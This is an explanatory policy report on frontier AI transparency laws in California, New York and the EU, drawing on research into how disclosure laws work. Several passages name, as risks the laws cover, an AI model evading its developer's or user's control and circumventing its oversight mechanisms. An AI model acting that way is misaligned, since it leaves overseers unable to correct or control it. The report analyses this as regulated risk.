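# Frontier AI transparency laws and the public's right to know about catastrophic risk

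## What are the three laws, and whom do they bind?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models to disclose how they handle the risk of large-scale harm from those models. California, New York and the European Union each have one. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The EU's rules are one chapter of a much larger statute, the AI Act, and apply to "general-purpose AI models".

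An AI model is the software underneath a product such as ChatGPT. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, until it can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Lawyers in the US call such software a foundation model. The industry calls the few most capable models at any given moment "frontier" models.

All three laws are mainly about information. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The RAISE Act does much the same, while the EU rules also require developers to reduce risk. Some of the information is published on company websites, and some goes only to government offices. Whether that satisfies a public right to know (the claim of people exposed to a hazard to have information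 about it) depends first on which companies the laws bind, and outsiders cannot always find that out.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 (fines possible since 2 August 2026) |
| Who runs it | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS); Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
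| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations for the heavier duties |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |

### California: a veto, a report and a narrower bill

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest AI models to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put the report's recommendations into law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the new bill was "much narrower than its predecessor"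 and took a "very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it on 29 September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The findings conclude that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". According to the committee's analysis, however, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but they can choose the form, so the law does little to standardise the reporting it requires.

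An earlier, stronger version of the bill passed the committee 10–0. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supported it, along with labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Lawmakers amended the bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what they removed.

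Several of the cuts reduced what outsiders can learn or how far they can trust it. The enacted law drops the earlier version's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The earlier version also required developers to publicly disclose their risk assessments for models used only inside the company; developers now send summaries to Cal OES in confidence. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm, and they exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith from the ban on false or misleading statements. The internal-use change is probably the largest loss to the public, because SB 53 itself treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model circumvents its oversight mechanisms.

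Other amendments shrank the law's reach and its force:

- The revenue line for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and foundation models below the computing threshold dropped out altogether.
- Developers under the revenue line now publish only a simpler report on each model.
- Whistleblower protection no longer extends to contractors.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
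- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law binds. The state's Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the legislature once a year.
- Cities and counties may not regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, under any measure adopted since the start of 2025.

SB 53 has no single regulator. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and only against a developer above the revenue threshold.

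### New York: a second law that came to resemble the first

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that the legislature pass agreed changes, known in New York as a chapter amendment. The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists among the changes the computing and revenue thresholds, which are the same as California's. The provisions on published safety frameworks now use California's language too, and those on transparency reports borrow from it.

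Another law firm, Davis Polk, advises developers to reuse their California compliance work for New York, and lists the remaining differences. New York's law has a shorter deadline for incident reports and no whistleblower protections. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with DFS and share the cost of running the scheme.

The power to make rules is the difference that could grow the most. DFS, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, will house an office that can issue regulations under the Act, and Wiley quotes a clause that lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Cal OES has no comparable power. The only regulations that SB 53 expressly lets it adopt designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's own incident-reporting duties. Of the two US laws, only New York's could therefore make more information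 public without a new vote of the legislature.

### The European Union: one chapter of a larger act

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Most of it governs uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The chapter on general-purpose models instead places duties on the model's provider, regardless of what customers later do with the model.

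Providers of new models had to comply with those duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later, as the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) sets out. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus. But the chapter on general-purpose models kept its original timetable, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

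The chapter has two tiers of duties. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Providers may follow the Code or demonstrate compliance another way.

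### Computing power and revenue

Each law's main test is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetical operations, such as a single multiplication. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, in under twelve days. It would reach the American threshold of 10^26 in almost four months. The Commission's guidelines also set a minimum of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, which the same data centre would reach in about three hours.

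Under SB 53, the computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company can therefore cross the threshold by building on a model that started below it. Frontier developers also include anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much computing power, so the law can bind a company before its model is finished.

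The US laws classify a model as a frontier model solely by whether it exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and said that further legislation might then be necessary.

The EU's legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, technical evaluation may show these capabilities, and the AI Act presumes them above 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. The power to designate gives the Commission discretion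 that regulators in California and New York don't have, but it makes the EU law somewhat less predictable.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare local firms the burden, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Commission describes the threshold as under review on its own page, and can change it by a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers in the statute. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

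The US laws require all frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million, the large frontier developers, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53 counts gross revenue for the preceding calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a takeover by a bigger company could push a developer over the threshold.

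Revenue is an imperfect measure of a developer's size. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little stays in the group with lighter duties, even if it trains the most powerful model. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it instructed the Department of Technology to review whether the definition captures "well-resourced" developers.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

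The US definition decides what developers above the revenue line have to assess and disclose, so its wording matters a good deal. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to one of two harms. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model need not be the sole cause, but the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

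- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk has four exclusions. It does not cover risk from information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Finally, a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property, so a market crash that wiped out $100 billion in equity would not by itself qualify. Property does include intangible property.

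A risk must meet every condition, so the definition is narrower than the phrase "catastrophic risk" suggests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes some of the risks it leaves out. If a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk is not catastrophic under the Act, however great the damage, because a human is in charge. For weapons, the model's expert help is enough, whoever gives the orders. The single-incident condition could exclude a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. The definition also excludes a risk of 49 deaths and, as worded, a risk of exactly 50.

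SB 53 has a second version of the definition for its whistleblower provisions, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". The law can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who warns about a smaller model.

New York's definition is nearly identical to California's. Wiley quotes one extra condition, that a model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the definition in Davis Polk's summary matches California's. If Wiley's quotation is exact, New York has defined catastrophic risk partly in terms of itself, and the DFS office may have to clarify the definition by regulation.

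The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum for casualties or dollar losses. According to CNA's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, the Commission applies the term to models with computing capabilities so advanced that they could significantly affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must address risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are also on the American list. They must also address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. A model that could manipulate voters on a large scale without causing deaths or property damage would concern the AI Office, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk in California or New York.

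The AI Act's breadth makes it harder for developers to know what it requires. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law, as a flexible and hard-to-define category, instead of resolving it. An American developer has a clearer checklist to work through, but a checklist with a high threshold also lets the developer conclude that a worrying risk needs no mention. Europe's vaguer category makes that conclusion harder to defend.

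### Can an outsider tell whom the laws cover?

The public often can't tell which companies the US laws bind, because coverage depends on computing power and revenue, and a private company need not make either public. The Institute for Law & AI found that, as of 26 January 2026, less than four weeks after SB 53 took effect, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's company. OpenAI was the only publicly known *large* frontier developer, and so the only company that an outsider could say with confidence owed the public the full set of disclosures.

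This finding reflected only what was publicly known, so the law may well have covered more companies even then. Google is not on the list, although its revenue undoubtedly exceeds $500 million, so the missing fact must be how much computation it used. Anthropic is also absent, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explicitly described it as a frontier model developer.

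The January count is now eleven months old and is best read as a minimum. Developers have since trained larger models, and OpenAI is probably no longer the only one above both thresholds. But SB 53 creates no register of covered companies and does not require companies to declare that they are covered, so there is no official list to replace the January one. A published safety framework suggests that a developer is covered but does not prove it, since the major developers were publishing frameworks before any law required them. Evidence from Europe does not settle the question either, because the EU's computing-power threshold is a tenth of the one in the US laws.

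The California Legislature partly anticipated the problem. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider their "external verifiability", with the aim of letting parties other than the developer check who falls under them. The department's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will not be binding, but they would be a natural place to propose a public register.

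New York will start with better records. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. DFS will therefore have a list of the companies that accept that the heavier duties apply to them. Neither Wiley nor Davis Polk mentions a duty to publish the list.

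The EU does best on paper. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the European Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. But no such list appears to be public as of December 2026. The Commission's page on the obligations lists an email address for providers' notifications but no models. Trade secrets may be part of the difficulty. The names of models on sale are hardly secret, but a provider could object that being listed reveals roughly how much computing power it used.

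Without the list, outsiders must rely on estimates. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have systemic-risk models. The Commission itself depends heavily on what it hears from providers, which must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and two other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on such self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report, including their computing power.

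The AI Office has also disclosed little about its first enforcement steps. On 29 August 2026 it sent formal requests for information to providers, some of them about safety and security. The Commission did not publicly identify the recipients of the safety requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Only providers of systemic-risk models must report incidents, so the questions suggest that the Commission considers both companies to be such providers.

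## What makes a disclosure law serve a public right to know?

A disclosure law helps the public only if people can get the information and use it. Governments have for decades required disclosure of other hazards, such as factory pollution and dirty restaurant kitchens, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Two traditions

One tradition gives people access to government records when they ask. The best-known American example is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which covers federal agencies. Anyone can request a record without giving a reason. The agency must reply by a deadline and may refuse only on grounds listed in the statute, one of which protects trade secrets. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must justify the refusal in court. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which compares eighteen disclosure policies, describes the purpose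 of such laws as holding officials to account.

Access on request often isn't enough for someone worried about a private company. The requester has to know, or guess, that a record exists. The law also covers only records the government holds, so requesters can't use it to get a company's internal files unless the company has given copies to an agency.

The other tradition requires organisations to publish specified facts without waiting for a request. Fung and colleagues call this "targeted transparency" because each law aims to reduce a particular risk. A well-known example is the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers must report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical every factory releases in a year, and the figures go into a public database,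 the Toxics Release Inventory. Other examples include nutrition labels on packaged food, which Congress required in 1990, and hygiene grades in restaurant windows.

People use the phrase "right to know" loosely. Fung and colleagues reserve it for laws that open government records, but Congress put it in the title of a law that compels publication. The AI laws need both approaches. A safety framework on a company's website is compelled publication, while a confidential report to a state office is a government record that the public can see only if access rules allow it.

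### How disclosure is supposed to reduce a risk

Fung and colleagues describe the route from publication to safety as an "action cycle". It has two parties, the disclosers who must publish and the users who receive the information, and it runs in steps:

1. The law makes the discloser publish facts that it might prefer to keep to itself.
2. Users notice the facts, understand them and revise their view of the product or the risk.
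3. Users act differently. They buy something else, sell their shares, or start a campaign.
4. The discloser notices the change and works out what caused it.
5. The discloser changes its product or practice, and the change reduces the risk.

The cycle can fail at any step. Suppose nutrition labels persuade shoppers to switch to low-fat biscuits, but the shoppers then eat so many more of them that their health does not improve. Fung and colleagues would say that this policy has effects but is not effective, because they call a policy effective only when disclosers respond in ways that significantly advance the law's aim.

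People are most likely to act on information that they value, can understand, and receive when and where they normally make the decision. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades do well on all three counts. Health inspectors score each restaurant on about a hundred criteria, and since 1998 managers have had to post the resulting letter grade, from A to C, at the entrance, where diners see it as they choose where to eat.

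The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie traced the whole cycle in a 2003 study. Before the county introduced the grades, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, an A raised revenue by about 5 percent, so diners were paying attention to the grades. Restaurants responded, and inspection scores also rose by about 5 percent. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which the grades were meant to reduce, fell by 20 percent.

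That last figure is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data, and the result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before grading began. Illness then dropped sharply across southern California in 1998, and they found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

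In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of southern California. This concession is damaging because those counties shared the outbreak.

The evidence for the earlier steps seems stronger, though higher inspection scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, reports some evidence that inspectors have grown more lenient over the years.

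*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, provides separate evidence for both halves of the cycle. It found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. Adding a warning to the low scorers' pages reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that carried the warning were less likely to receive a second one. These findings show changes in demand and hygiene, but they don't establish that fewer diners got sick.

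### Eight American policies compared

In the chapter *What Makes Transparency Work?*, Fung and colleagues rated eight American policies by how far each had achieved its aim. They chose these eight because other researchers had already evaluated them quantitatively.

| Policy | Enacted | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | 1933–34 | Highly effective | Investors and analysts use the figures, and managers watch the share price |
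| Los Angeles restaurant grades | 1997 | Highly effective | Diners see a simple grade as they choose |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex and income | 1975 | Highly effective | Community groups used the data against banks that needed approval for mergers |
| Toxic releases from factories | 1986 | Moderately effective | Regulators used the data, but residents mostly did not |
| Nutrition labels | 1990 | Moderately effective | Many shoppers go by price and taste or misread the label, and restaurant food is exempt |
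| Hazardous chemicals at work | 1983 | Moderately effective | Workers understood only about 60 percent of the data sheets, but some employers switched to safer chemicals |
| Deaths after heart surgery, New York and Pennsylvania | 1990 and 1992 | Ineffective | Patients and referring doctors made little use of the reports |
| Plant closures and mass layoffs | 1988 | Ineffective | Sixty days' notice came after the company had already decided |

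The ratings fit the theory well, since policies generally worked where both users and disclosers had made the information part of their routine decisions. But the sample is small, and policies that attract quantitative studies may differ from those that don't. Fung and colleagues also judged for themselves how well each policy fitted the theory, presumably knowing how the studies had turned out, which makes the match weaker evidence. The high rating for restaurant grades rests partly on the disputed fall in hospital admissions.

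Toxic-release reporting, one of the more instructive cases for AI, worked better than its small readership would suggest. Home buyers and job-seekers hardly looked at the data, but executives at some major companies announced cuts in releases of as much as 90 percent as soon as they had to publish, and reported releases fell substantially over the next decade. Federal officials who had wanted stricter rules for years could now use the data to argue for them, and companies expected new regulation and bad publicity. Part of the reported decline was not real, however. Companies could estimate their releases in several ways, and some reported reductions after only changing the method.

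Mortgage disclosure also worked through a small group of readers. Community organisations and federal regulators looked up banks' records on lending to black customers, but few people applying for a loan did. Regulators had to consider whether a bank was meeting local credit needs before they approved a merger, so banks planning one took the data very seriously and tended to improve their lending before they applied for approval.

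The rating for heart surgery seems too low for New York. In Pennsylvania, 87 percent of cardiologists in one survey said that the state's reports had little or no influence on where they sent patients. But in New York, early research found that death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell significantly in the first three years of reporting. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that New York's system may be moderately effective. Patients do not seem to have caused the improvement by choosing better hospitals, since those hospitals gained no market share, but hospitals with very poor ratings still improved.

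In all three cases, organisations changed their behaviour although most of the public never read what they disclosed.

### Ten principles, and the politics that get in their way

In the book's last chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, Fung, Graham and Weil set out ten principles for designing a disclosure policy:

1. Make the information easy for ordinary citizens to use, which starts with finding out how they make decisions.
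2. Strengthen the groups that represent users, for example by giving them a formal role as watchdogs.
3. Help disclosers understand how and why users' choices have changed. A chief executive who has to certify the data is likelier to follow its impact.
4. Design the system so that some disclosers benefit from it.
5. Choose measures that are accurate and allow comparison.
6. Match the content and format to users' attention and understanding, with the underlying facts available to those who want them.
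7. Fund regular analysis, feedback and revision, so that the benchmarks don't go out of date.
8. Impose substantial penalties for failing to report and for misreporting.
9. Enforce the rules rigorously, because penalties on paper are not enough. Nobody systematically audits the toxic-release data, so nobody knows how accurate they are.
10. Combine disclosure with other regulation. Los Angeles could not grade restaurants without a public inspection service.

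Lawmakers who accept all ten still have to get them through a legislature. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, an earlier chapter by the same authors, warns that the companies that have to disclose dominate the politics. Disclosure imposes costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits thinly over a large public, so the companies have a stronger reason to organise. The argument comes from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. A disaster like Bhopal can upset the balance long enough for a law to pass, but the companies stay interested in the subject after public attention moves on, which it soon does.

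A failed proposal on medical errors shows how this works. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, reported that mistakes in American hospitals killed at least 44,000 people a year. It urged lawmakers to make hospitals publicly disclose errors that caused death or serious injury. Groups representing doctors and hospitals formed a coalition against the idea, arguing that doctors would hide mistakes to avoid liability. Large employers that paid for health care might have been powerful allies for patients, but they preferred to negotiate with hospitals directly. According to *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the proposed law never got out of committee. SB 53 did pass, but without the independent audits that an earlier version had required.

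Disclosure laws can also become stronger over time. Until 1963, American companies did not have to disclose which accounting methods they used. Financial reporting has since become broader and more accurate, mostly in bursts after scandals, and many more people use it. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* attributes such progress to sustained pressure from organised users and to support from disclosers who decide that the law benefits them. Some food manufacturers came to support nutrition labels because they wanted to avoid differing state rules and to sell healthier products. An AI developer that already publishes its safety methods could have a similar reason to want its rivals to do the same.

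### Seven tests for a disclosure law

Together, the two traditions suggest seven tests, each with a question that an outsider can put to a law.

| Test | Diagnostic question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Can any member of the public get the information, either unasked or on request? | Access laws, which make openness the rule and list the exceptions |
| Timeliness | Does the information arrive while somebody can still change the outcome? | Deadlines in access laws; the failure of layoff notices |
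| Usability | Can a competent outsider judge the risk from it? | Principles 1 and 6 |
| Comparability | Can that outsider compare one company, or one year, with another? | Principle 5 |
| Accuracy | Does anyone independent of the company check it? | Principles 5 and 9 |
| Enforcement | Does hiding or distorting the facts cost a company more than disclosing them? | Principles 8 and 9; the right to sue over a refusal |
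| Durability | Does somebody have both the power and the motive to improve the duty later? | Principles 2, 4 and 7 |

The third and tenth principles have no test of their own. The third, helping disclosers understand their users, matters a good deal to a food company with millions of customers, but probably less to a handful of AI developers that closely follow what regulators and reporters say about them. The tenth, combining disclosure with other regulation, concerns whether disclosure is enough, since a disclosure law can inform the public well and still leave it in danger.

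Doing well on one test can make another harder to pass. A letter grade is easy to understand and compare, but it omits detail that an expert would want. A report filed within days of an accident is more likely to contain mistakes than one that follows a long investigation. The doctors who opposed public error reports were protecting themselves, but they were right that people who expect punishment for a mistake have a reason to conceal it. A law may therefore do poorly on one test because of a deliberate tradeoff, in which case an evaluation of the law should consider whether the tradeoff was a good one.

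### Who would use information about a catastrophe?

Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade in its window, but people can't protect themselves from a catastrophe through their choices as consumers. If someone used an AI model to help start a pandemic, people who had never used the model would die along with its customers.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the action cycle to AI. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* lists six conditions under which disclosure works best:

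- Missing information contributes substantially to the risk, and someone can supply it.
- People agree on how to measure improvement.
- It is practical to communicate the facts.
- Users have the will and the ability to make better choices.
- Disclosers are able to reduce the risk.
- It is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others.

Catastrophic risk from AI at least partly meets the first and fifth conditions, because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, and they can change how they test, secure and release them. The other conditions are much harder to meet. There is no agreed unit of catastrophic risk comparable to grams of fat, and most people have no obvious way to act on a warning. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) add in their policy brief *Transparency Policies* that individuals and organisations systematically exaggerate catastrophic risks,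 so publicity can also cause overreaction.

The last condition is the strongest reason not to rely on disclosure alone. Congress banned leaded petrol, rather than labelling the pumps and letting drivers choose, because lead can damage children's brains and legislators would not accept that some communities should breathe more of it than others. The case for individual choice is no better when the hazard is a weapon or a cyberattack that could kill bystanders. Fung, Graham and Weil would probably agree, since they present disclosure as a complement to other regulation and never as a replacement for it.

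Disclosure can still help if the users are people who act on the public's behalf. That is why the usability test asks about a competent outsider, although Fung, Graham and Weil put the ordinary citizen first. Company accounts are far too complicated for most investors, and financial disclosure works largely because analysts and brokers interpret them. For AI, the equivalent readers would be:

- researchers, who can check whether a developer's evidence supports its claims;
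- journalists, who can tell everyone else when it doesn't;
- insurers, who can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it;
- legislators, who can tighten the law;
- voters, who can replace the legislators.

Each of these groups needs both the information and some leverage over the developer. Community groups could get banks to change because bank mergers required a regulator's approval. Insurers have leverage only if developers want or need insurance, and legislators have it only if they are willing to act. Journalists have some leverage through developers' reputations, but reputational pressure worked best on polluters while the first toxic-release figures were still shocking. Share prices fell after the first news reports, and Fung and colleagues found little evidence of a lasting response from local residents.

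Expert readers can also get things wrong. Many journalists judged the danger to health by pounds of toxic waste, although some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others. Their headlines about the "worst" polluters encouraged companies to cut the weight of their waste when they should have been cutting toxicity and exposure. Any single number for AI safety would carry the same risk, especially one that was easy to report and only loosely connected to danger.

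### Does disclosure change anything?

Sceptics doubt that even well-placed readers make much difference. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most people find mandated disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. Zalnieriute warns that transparency can serve large technology companies by creating an illusion of change. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw on both to criticise laws that require AI developers to describe their training data, and they identify three fallacies.

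The first, which they call the specification gap, is that disclosing the facts a law requires often cannot achieve the law's stated aim. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal information. A general description of the dataset will not tell her. She would need to query the data itself, and no current data transparency law requires developers to allow this.

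The second is the enforcement gap, between what companies must disclose and what anyone does to make sure it is accurate. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Fung, Graham and Weil attributed the labels' middling results mainly to shoppers' habits and exempt foods, but the vitamin figures suggest that inaccurate labels deserved more of the blame.

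Shen and colleagues find the same weakness in AB 2013, California's 2024 training-data law. It names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. The likely penalty, under the state's general unfair competition law, is at most $2,500 per violation. Full disclosure may also give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, so breaking the law can cost a developer less than complying. Developers could be similarly tempted to withhold safety information if they expected lawyers to quote it after an accident.

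The third fallacy, the impact gap, is to assume that disclosure will change what developers do or what the public understands. This is the most fundamental of the three objections because even an accurate, well-enforced disclosure might have no effect. Lawmakers can close the first two gaps by requiring better information and paying someone to check it.

Despite their objections, Shen and colleagues still want lawmakers to give one agency primary responsibility for enforcement, with adequate resources and penalties in proportion to the violation. The tests for usability, accuracy and enforcement cover their first two objections. The evidence on impact is mixed, but some of it suggests that disclosure can change behavior. Banks lent more fairly before mergers, and some employers replaced dangerous chemicals after a law required them to tell workers about them. In one early survey of that law,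 30 percent of employers said they had adopted safer substances.

The sceptics also depend on disclosure for their own work. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote both the restaurant study and the 2026 paper, has found inconsistent scoring by restaurant inspectors in New York and grade inflation in San Diego. In *Fudging the nudge*, he argues for "transparency about transparency", meaning that governments should release detailed inspection data so that outsiders can examine how well a programme works. If outsiders can see that a disclosure law is failing, it can at least be corrected.

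A further reply, from the access tradition, is that people are entitled to information about a hazard because they are exposed to it, so a disclosure law can be justified without proof that they used the information well. A person who lives beside a chemical plant has a claim to know what it releases even if she neither moves away nor complains. This is a good argument for publishing more, but it does not support publishing false or unreadable information, which leaves people no better informed than before.

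Counting catastrophes will not settle the dispute for AI. A handful of outbreaks accounted for most food-poisoning admissions in California, and Ho and colleagues concluded that even improved study designs could not reliably detect a substantial effect from the grades. AI catastrophes should be far rarer than salmonella outbreaks, so evidence about the AI laws will have to come from earlier in the cycle, such as cases in which an outsider finds a flaw in a developer's safety framework and the developer fixes it.

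## What must AI developers publish?

California and, from January 2027, New York require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model they release. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training data. In the EU, only the voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers to publish safety information, and only under certain conditions.

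### The frontier AI framework

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and comply with it. The California Legislature requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
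3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and test whether the safeguards work;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) against theft and tampering;
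8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out all these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model triggers further action by its developer. A developer might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus needs stronger safeguards before release. Its framework would then describe how it chose that threshold, how it tests whether a model has reached it, and what it does if one has.

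SB 53 lets developers decide which tests to run, which safeguards to use and how much risk is too much. A developer could set its thresholds so high that none of its models would reach them, and its framework would still describe its approach to thresholds. It could probably also write that it rarely uses third parties, since the Assembly committee that analysed the bill understood the duty as explaining *whether* and how a developer manages these risks.

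SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk. It does not require them to report measurements in a fixed format, like the grams per serving on a nutrition label, that would let readers compare developers.

Lawmakers had some reason to write the law this way, because methods for testing frontier models are still developing and a standard written into a statute could be out of date within a year. In its findings, the legislature refers to using industry expertise and recognising leading safety practices, which is easier if developers can try different methods. The legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the Act contains no general duty to do so. A developer with weak safeguards can therefore satisfy SB 53 if its framework is honest and complete.

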